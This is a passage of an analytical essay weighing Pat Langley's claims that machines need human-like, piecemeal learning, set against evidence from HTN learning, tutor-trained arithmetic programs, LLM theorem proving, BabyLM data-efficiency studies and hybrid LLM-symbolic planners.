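1. Find the hierarchy. A program that solved a sample problem by working backward from the goal already has one: the parcel must come off the truck at the destination, so the truck must get there, so someone must load the parcel first. Other programs search many solutions for sequences that recur.
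2. Unify the method heads. A head is the name of the task a method performs. If one solution sends a parcel by truck and another by plane, the learner should recognize two methods for the same task. It can do so by giving one name to all methods that achieve the same goal. Shared names also let a method call itself, as when clearing a block requires clearing the block on top of it.
3. Find the conditions. The learner can work out from a single solution why each step was possible, but the resulting conditions are often too narrow. Comparing successes with failures gives more general conditions, but usually takes more data or works only for simple combinations.

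Langley calls the third step the weakest link. He concedes that existing programs find conditions more slowly than people do, and that after two decades of research, learning has not replaced building HTNs by hand. La, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models*, that earlier HTN-learning programs need many solutions in symbolic form.

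Learning more methods can slow a planner down if checking them takes longer than the search they save. Langley notes that nobody has reported this for HTNs, but he expects it in complex domains. No one had experimentally compared programs that reason about individual solutions with programs that look for statistical regularities across many. His preference for the first approach therefore rests on how people learn rather than on a demonstrated advantage in this field.

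### Learning arithmetic from a tutor

The closest comparison with human learners comes from *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, whose program practiced on two computer tutors, one for adding and multiplying fractions and one for adding three-digit numbers in columns. The program could request a worked example of any step, and the tutor marked each step the program attempted as right or wrong.

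The program learns each skill with three separate mechanisms. Suppose the tutor adds 7 and 5 and writes 2. "How-learning" searches for a calculation that explains the 2, such as taking the last digit of 7 + 5. "Where-learning" finds which positions the calculation applies to, so the skill transfers to the next column. "When-learning" uses right and wrong attempts to work out the conditions for using the skill.

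The researchers compared this program with one that had only two mechanisms, and with learners that used a single mechanism to map each situation to an action. The table shows how many problems each needed before its average error fell below 10%.

| Learner | Fractions | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural reinforcement learner, with worked examples | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree, with worked examples | 1,944 | 7,816 |
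| Two mechanisms | 17 | 270 |
| Three mechanisms | 20 | 19 |
| Students | about 9–14 | no data |

The decision tree needed fewer problems than the neural learner, but it still needed thousands in column addition, so learning symbolic structures isn't enough to match people. Dividing the learning among specialized mechanisms helped far more. This supports Langley's emphasis on modular skills and suggests that how a program learns them matters more than whether they are symbolic.

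The single-mechanism learners also started with less knowledge. In the fractions tutor, the neural learner had to choose among 2,702 actions, most of which put a particular number in a particular box. The three-mechanism program already knew how to add, multiply and check whether two numbers were equal. In column addition, its examples also identified the numbers used in each step. The researchers reply that in similar earlier experiments, reinforcement learners with comparable built-in operations still needed thousands of attempts.

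The human figure is also approximate. The students already knew something about fractions, so the researchers shifted the students' learning curve by six problems to match the program's initial error rate of 30%. With this shift, the students reached the 10% error threshold sooner, but the program improved faster afterward and got below 1% error after about 130 problems.

Langley complains that many cognitive systems only learn to get faster at what they can already do, and this is true of much HTN learning. If a planner has correct descriptions of all the actions and unlimited time, it can solve the sample problems by search, and the methods it learns only shorten that search. But a large enough saving can make a problem solvable in practice, as the drop from 531,441 paths to 243 suggests. Langley also lists learning the effects of actions and inventing new descriptive relations among the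 field's unsolved challenges, so he accepts that designers still supply too much. The criticism doesn't apply to Cobweb, which starts without any categories and makes mistakes while it forms them.

### Agents in a changing world

Langley wants these abilities in agents that must cope with changing surroundings. His 2022 essay on open-world learning describes an agent that performs acceptably until a sudden, unannounced change makes its knowledge inaccurate. The agent then has to notice the change and repair its knowledge after limited experience. His example is a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest when a spider's web tangles a rotor or fog reduces visibility. Batch learning would need many labeled cases of the new conditions. Reinforcement learning usually needs many runs on a simulator, and nobody would have a simulator for an unfamiliar place.

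The running averages that protect Cobweb/4V from forgetting could slow its learning when conditions change. Suppose the commuter's bus has taken 20 minutes on each of 999 rides, and then roadworks raise the time to 40. After ten slow rides, the running average is still only 20.2 minutes. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way toward each new observation would have reached 33. Cobweb can also put the slow rides in a new category and leave the old one intact. The experiments on forgetting didn't test how quickly it adapts to such a change.

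Langley calls for an agent that handles such changes explicitly. It would store concepts, maps of places, skills and knowledge of natural processes, and use them to predict what happens next. When an observation differed enough from the prediction, the agent would propose several revisions to its knowledge, evaluate them and adopt the best. Because the types of knowledge are fixed, it would have fewer revisions to consider. Langley offers this as an outline for future theories and reports no agent that does all of this.

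Langley also wants agents that can revise their own motives. A runner who injures a knee may give up racing and come to value golf or coaching, and a drone with a damaged rotor might have to abandon some objectives. Such an agent would be hard to evaluate, because it could succeed by its own standards by placing a high value on every situation. He suggests allowing only gradual changes in motives, and accepts that other constraints may be necessary.

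## Does the success of models trained on massive data refute the argument?

The argument contains three claims that evidence can support or refute separately: that people learn the way Langley describes, that learning this way needs less data, and that machines must learn this way to reach high-level cognition. The success of LLMs refutes the third claim. It provides little evidence about how people learn, and the amount of text LLMs need is evidence that people learn from less.

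Langley asserts the claims about people and data outright. His 2022 abstract lists the features of human learning as findings and credits them with making it rapid. He is more careful about machines. He claims only that reproducing human learning "would offer better ways to acquire expertise", and in the talk he argues that renewed links with psychology would help AI towards human-level intelligence. Neither statement means that human-like learning is necessary. But he also says in the talk that the loss of those links has hurt researchers' ability to build machines with human-level intelligence, and a reader could easily take the "central role" in the 2016 title to mean a necessary one. The claim that human-like learning is necessary is worth testing, even though refuting it wouldn't refute everything Langley wrote.

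### Proving theorems

In the talk, Langley gives theorem proving as an example of the complex reasoning that makes people intelligent. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

The conjecture implies that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, the models' proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two famous problems that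 follow from this conjecture. OpenAI had the proof on October 18, and by the next day it had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had also released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a program might find by checking many cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

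Machines can therefore do one of the things Langley uses to define intelligence, at a level very few people reach, without learning as people do. A defender could limit the claim to abilities these proofs didn't require, such as coping with a sudden change after little experience. But the claim would then cover only learning quickly rather than high-level cognition in general.

Langley's weaker claim, that human-like learning offers better ways to acquire expertise, depends on what "better" means. Once trained, models built on massive data have done far more than Cobweb and the programs that learn HTNs, but human-like learning may still require less experience.

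### Do these models think in the way Langley describes?

One reply is that such models do more than fit patterns in text. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them to solve problems as well as to predict text. In a common form of this training, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

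The reply is right about how the models solve problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the 372 results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is far too few for an exhaustive search. If each step of a proof offered only ten options, a 20-step proof would have 10²⁰ possible paths. The models must have some way to choose promising steps, which is what Newell and Simon meant by heuristic search. OpenAI also used search on a larger scale for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts that effort at roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars.

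It is hard to judge how closely this search resembles a mathematician's. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

The reply doesn't save the claim about learning, though. The pupil who subtracted 3 from both sides worked out why the step failed and stored one rule after one equation. A checker's score shows only whether an attempt succeeded, and the training algorithm uses it to change many parameters slightly, over a very large number of attempts. Problem solving contributes to learning here, as Langley would expect, but the learning is neither piecemeal nor rapid. The reply replaces the claim that machines must learn as people do with the claim that they must search and reason as people do. The theorem proofs are good evidence for that second claim, which is as much Newell and Simon's as Langley's.

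### How much language does a child need?

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies finding that children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Chinchilla, an LLM from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 140,000 years to hear as many. This comparison comes from the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child receives.

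The main limits are 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025, rereading has also been limited. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one entry, a model in the larger category can now read up to a billion words, counting repeats. This is still 20 times what a five-year-old has heard.

The usual test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. PoSH-Bench works in the same way but tests rarer constructions, which linguists have long thought hard to learn from what children hear. Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from several years of research:

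| Learner | Words in training text | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the best model | 10 million | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | BLiMP | 75% |
| Individual adults | – | BLiMP | about 90% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 65% |

The newest entries haven't closed the gap. The 2026 competition added a category for models of English, Dutch and Chinese. In September, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) listed the category's best scores so far as 80.75% on the English version of the test, 81.70% on the Dutch version and 78.60% on the Chinese version.

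Neural networks can thus learn a lot of grammar from a child-sized amount of text, but they still do poorly when grammar depends on the structure of the whole sentence. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner following the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would produce "is the boy who smiling is happy?" In the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on child-sized data tended to follow such surface rules. They did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words helped no more than training on 10 million.

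These results support the claim that people need less data, but they don't show why. Langley argues that people use what they already know. Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with constraints specific to language, which rule out most grammars before the children hear a word. Either would give the child a strong bias. Bazin and colleagues say that the models' failures neither prove nor disprove the need for innate grammar. Those failures don't prove Langley's explanation either. More direct evidence comes from Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning, a program that learned arithmetic from about as many problems as students need, but it started with much of the relevant knowledge.

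The competition has also produced evidence that LLMs and children learn differently. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Arranging the text by hand from simple to complex, roughly as a child meets it, hasn't consistently helped. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and LLMs perform different computations. This is plausible but uncertain, because researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Even if the inference is right, it isn't evidence that people learn one cognitive structure at a time.

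### Are such comparisons fair?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?" that comparisons between people and neural networks are often biased against the networks, partly because researchers undercount human experience. A child who has seen a single hairbrush has seen it from many angles and in changing light, while a network would need a separate image for each view. The brain also replays memories during sleep, which amounts to further training. Buckner also complains that critics measure networks against an exaggerated picture of human ability, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation".

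The point about undercounting is strong for images, where it weakens the contrast between a child's few hairbrushes and a network's thousands of handwritten digits. It is weaker for language, because the 50 million words already include repetitions. Even if a child mentally rehearsed every word 100 times, the total would be 5 billion words, and Chinchilla would still have seen 280 times as many. BabyLM's organizers once used a similar argument to justify unlimited rereading, saying that people can return to their memories and keep learning from them. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers did not justify this assumption about how children acquire grammar.

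However, word counts leave out what a child sees, touches and does while listening. A child who hears "cup" as someone hands her one gets information that the word alone doesn't carry. Nobody knows how much text would provide the same information, so the ratio of words measures only the difference in language input, not in total experience.

The BabyLM comparison mostly avoids the exaggeration Buckner describes, since its human baseline is the roughly 90% that individual adults achieve, not a perfect score. The test may even favor the models, because they only have to rank the better of two sentences higher, while people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

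### Learning from a prompt

After training, LLMs can also learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt lists "plum: dax", "hammer: wug", "pear: dax" and "saw: wug", and ends with "apple:". A capable LLM will continue with "dax". The labels are meaningless, so the model must have learned from the examples that one goes with fruit and the other with tools.

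This has several of the features Langley lists. The model needs only a few cases. It relies on knowledge it already has, since it couldn't have found the pattern without some grasp of what plums and hammers have in common. It can also combine what it has just picked up with other abilities, for instance by explaining the labels in French.

The main difference is that what a model learns in context is lost once the prompt is gone. A pupil who solves an equation may keep a new rule for life, but a model that proves a theorem doesn't get better at mathematics unless its developers use the proof in later training. In-context learning therefore isn't piecemeal growth, because it adds no permanent structure to the model's expertise.

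Developers can make the learning last by having software save notes and insert them into later prompts. This preserves discrete pieces of knowledge but leaves the model unchanged. They can also train the model further, which changes its parameters but risks catastrophic forgetting. Saving notes is closer to Langley's account because a person can add, correct or delete a single note.

Learning a new task quickly no longer sets people apart from LLMs, which can do so in context from a few examples. A critic might object that LLMs first needed trillions of words of training, but Langley's count of examples also leaves out earlier experience, such as the pupil's years of arithmetic. People and LLMs still differ in how much prior experience they need and in whether they retain what they learn.

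### Combining the two kinds of learning

Some researchers never accepted that they had to choose between cognitive structures and statistical learning. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake and colleagues, appeared in the same year as Langley's paper. It distinguished between recognizing patterns, which treats prediction as the main goal, and building models of the world that explain what happens and why. Lake and his colleagues thought people built such models much more than neural networks did. But they wanted to build on neural networks, and saw promise in combining them with ideas from psychology and computer science, such as attention and working memory.

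Later events partly bear this out. The transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, uses a form of attention to select the relevant parts of a text. But its designers didn't give it explicit models of objects or other minds, which Lake and colleagues also considered essential.

The model in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* is a closer combination. Each of its hypotheses pairs a short description in English with a program in Python. After examples e₁ to e_T, the probability of a hypothesis h follows from Bayes' rule:

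p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

The first factor on the right favors short descriptions, and the others favor programs that fit the examples. Since nobody can list every possible program, the model keeps a small set of candidates. When a new example arrives, an LLM suggests revisions, and the formula determines which candidates remain.

The researchers tested the model on 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers, which people had learned from a series of examples. With only five suggestions from the LLM, it predicted how hard people found each procedure far better than an earlier symbolic program that searched up to 500,000 candidates. A version that considered all the examples at once matched people's results less closely, which supports Langley's claim that people learn incrementally.

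A second test, on categories of numbers, showed anchoring in both people and the model. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is "numbers around 30", and hold on to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the 31. A distracting memory task strengthened the effect in people, and the researchers imitated this by cutting the model's set of candidates from 70 to 20.

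The comparison of five suggestions with 500,000 also shows that massive training can help limit a symbolic learner's search. Symbolic learners have always needed good rules of thumb for this, and people had to write them. Here a statistical learner supplies the suggestions, and the system uses explicit hypotheses to keep track of the evidence. The researchers chose plain LLMs over models with extra training in reasoning because they think human association is more like learning to predict text, and because they needed many plausible suggestions rather than one best answer.

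A planner can use an LLM in a similar way and keep what it learns. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, extended ChatHTN, an HTN planner that asks ChatGPT for help when it has no method for a task. In one of their examples, a drone has to rescue Maria, a survivor at a place called Zulu:

1. The planner has no method for rescuing a survivor, so it sends ChatGPT the task, the current situation and the basic actions available. ChatGPT suggests that the drone fly to Zulu, pick Maria up, fly to the safe haven and set her down.
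2. The planner simulates these actions to check that each is possible and that Maria ends up in the safe haven. If the check fails, it rejects the suggestion.
3. It works backward from the result to find the conditions that the sequence needs, such as the existence of a safe haven.
4. It replaces the names with variables and stores the result as a new method. When it has to rescue John, it uses the method without asking ChatGPT.

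The planner learns from a single case because it can explain why the case worked, much as the explanation-based programs of the 1980s did. Applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds, instead of the several seconds needed to query ChatGPT. On problems of delivering packages and rescuing survivors, the extended planner made fewer queries than before and solved at least as many problems.

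Xu and Muñoz-Avila wrote a complete set of methods by hand and removed one at a time, so the planner never had to learn a whole domain. They also deleted the learned methods after each problem. The experiments therefore show that the planner can reuse a new method within one problem, but not that its expertise grows from one problem to the next, as piecemeal learning requires.
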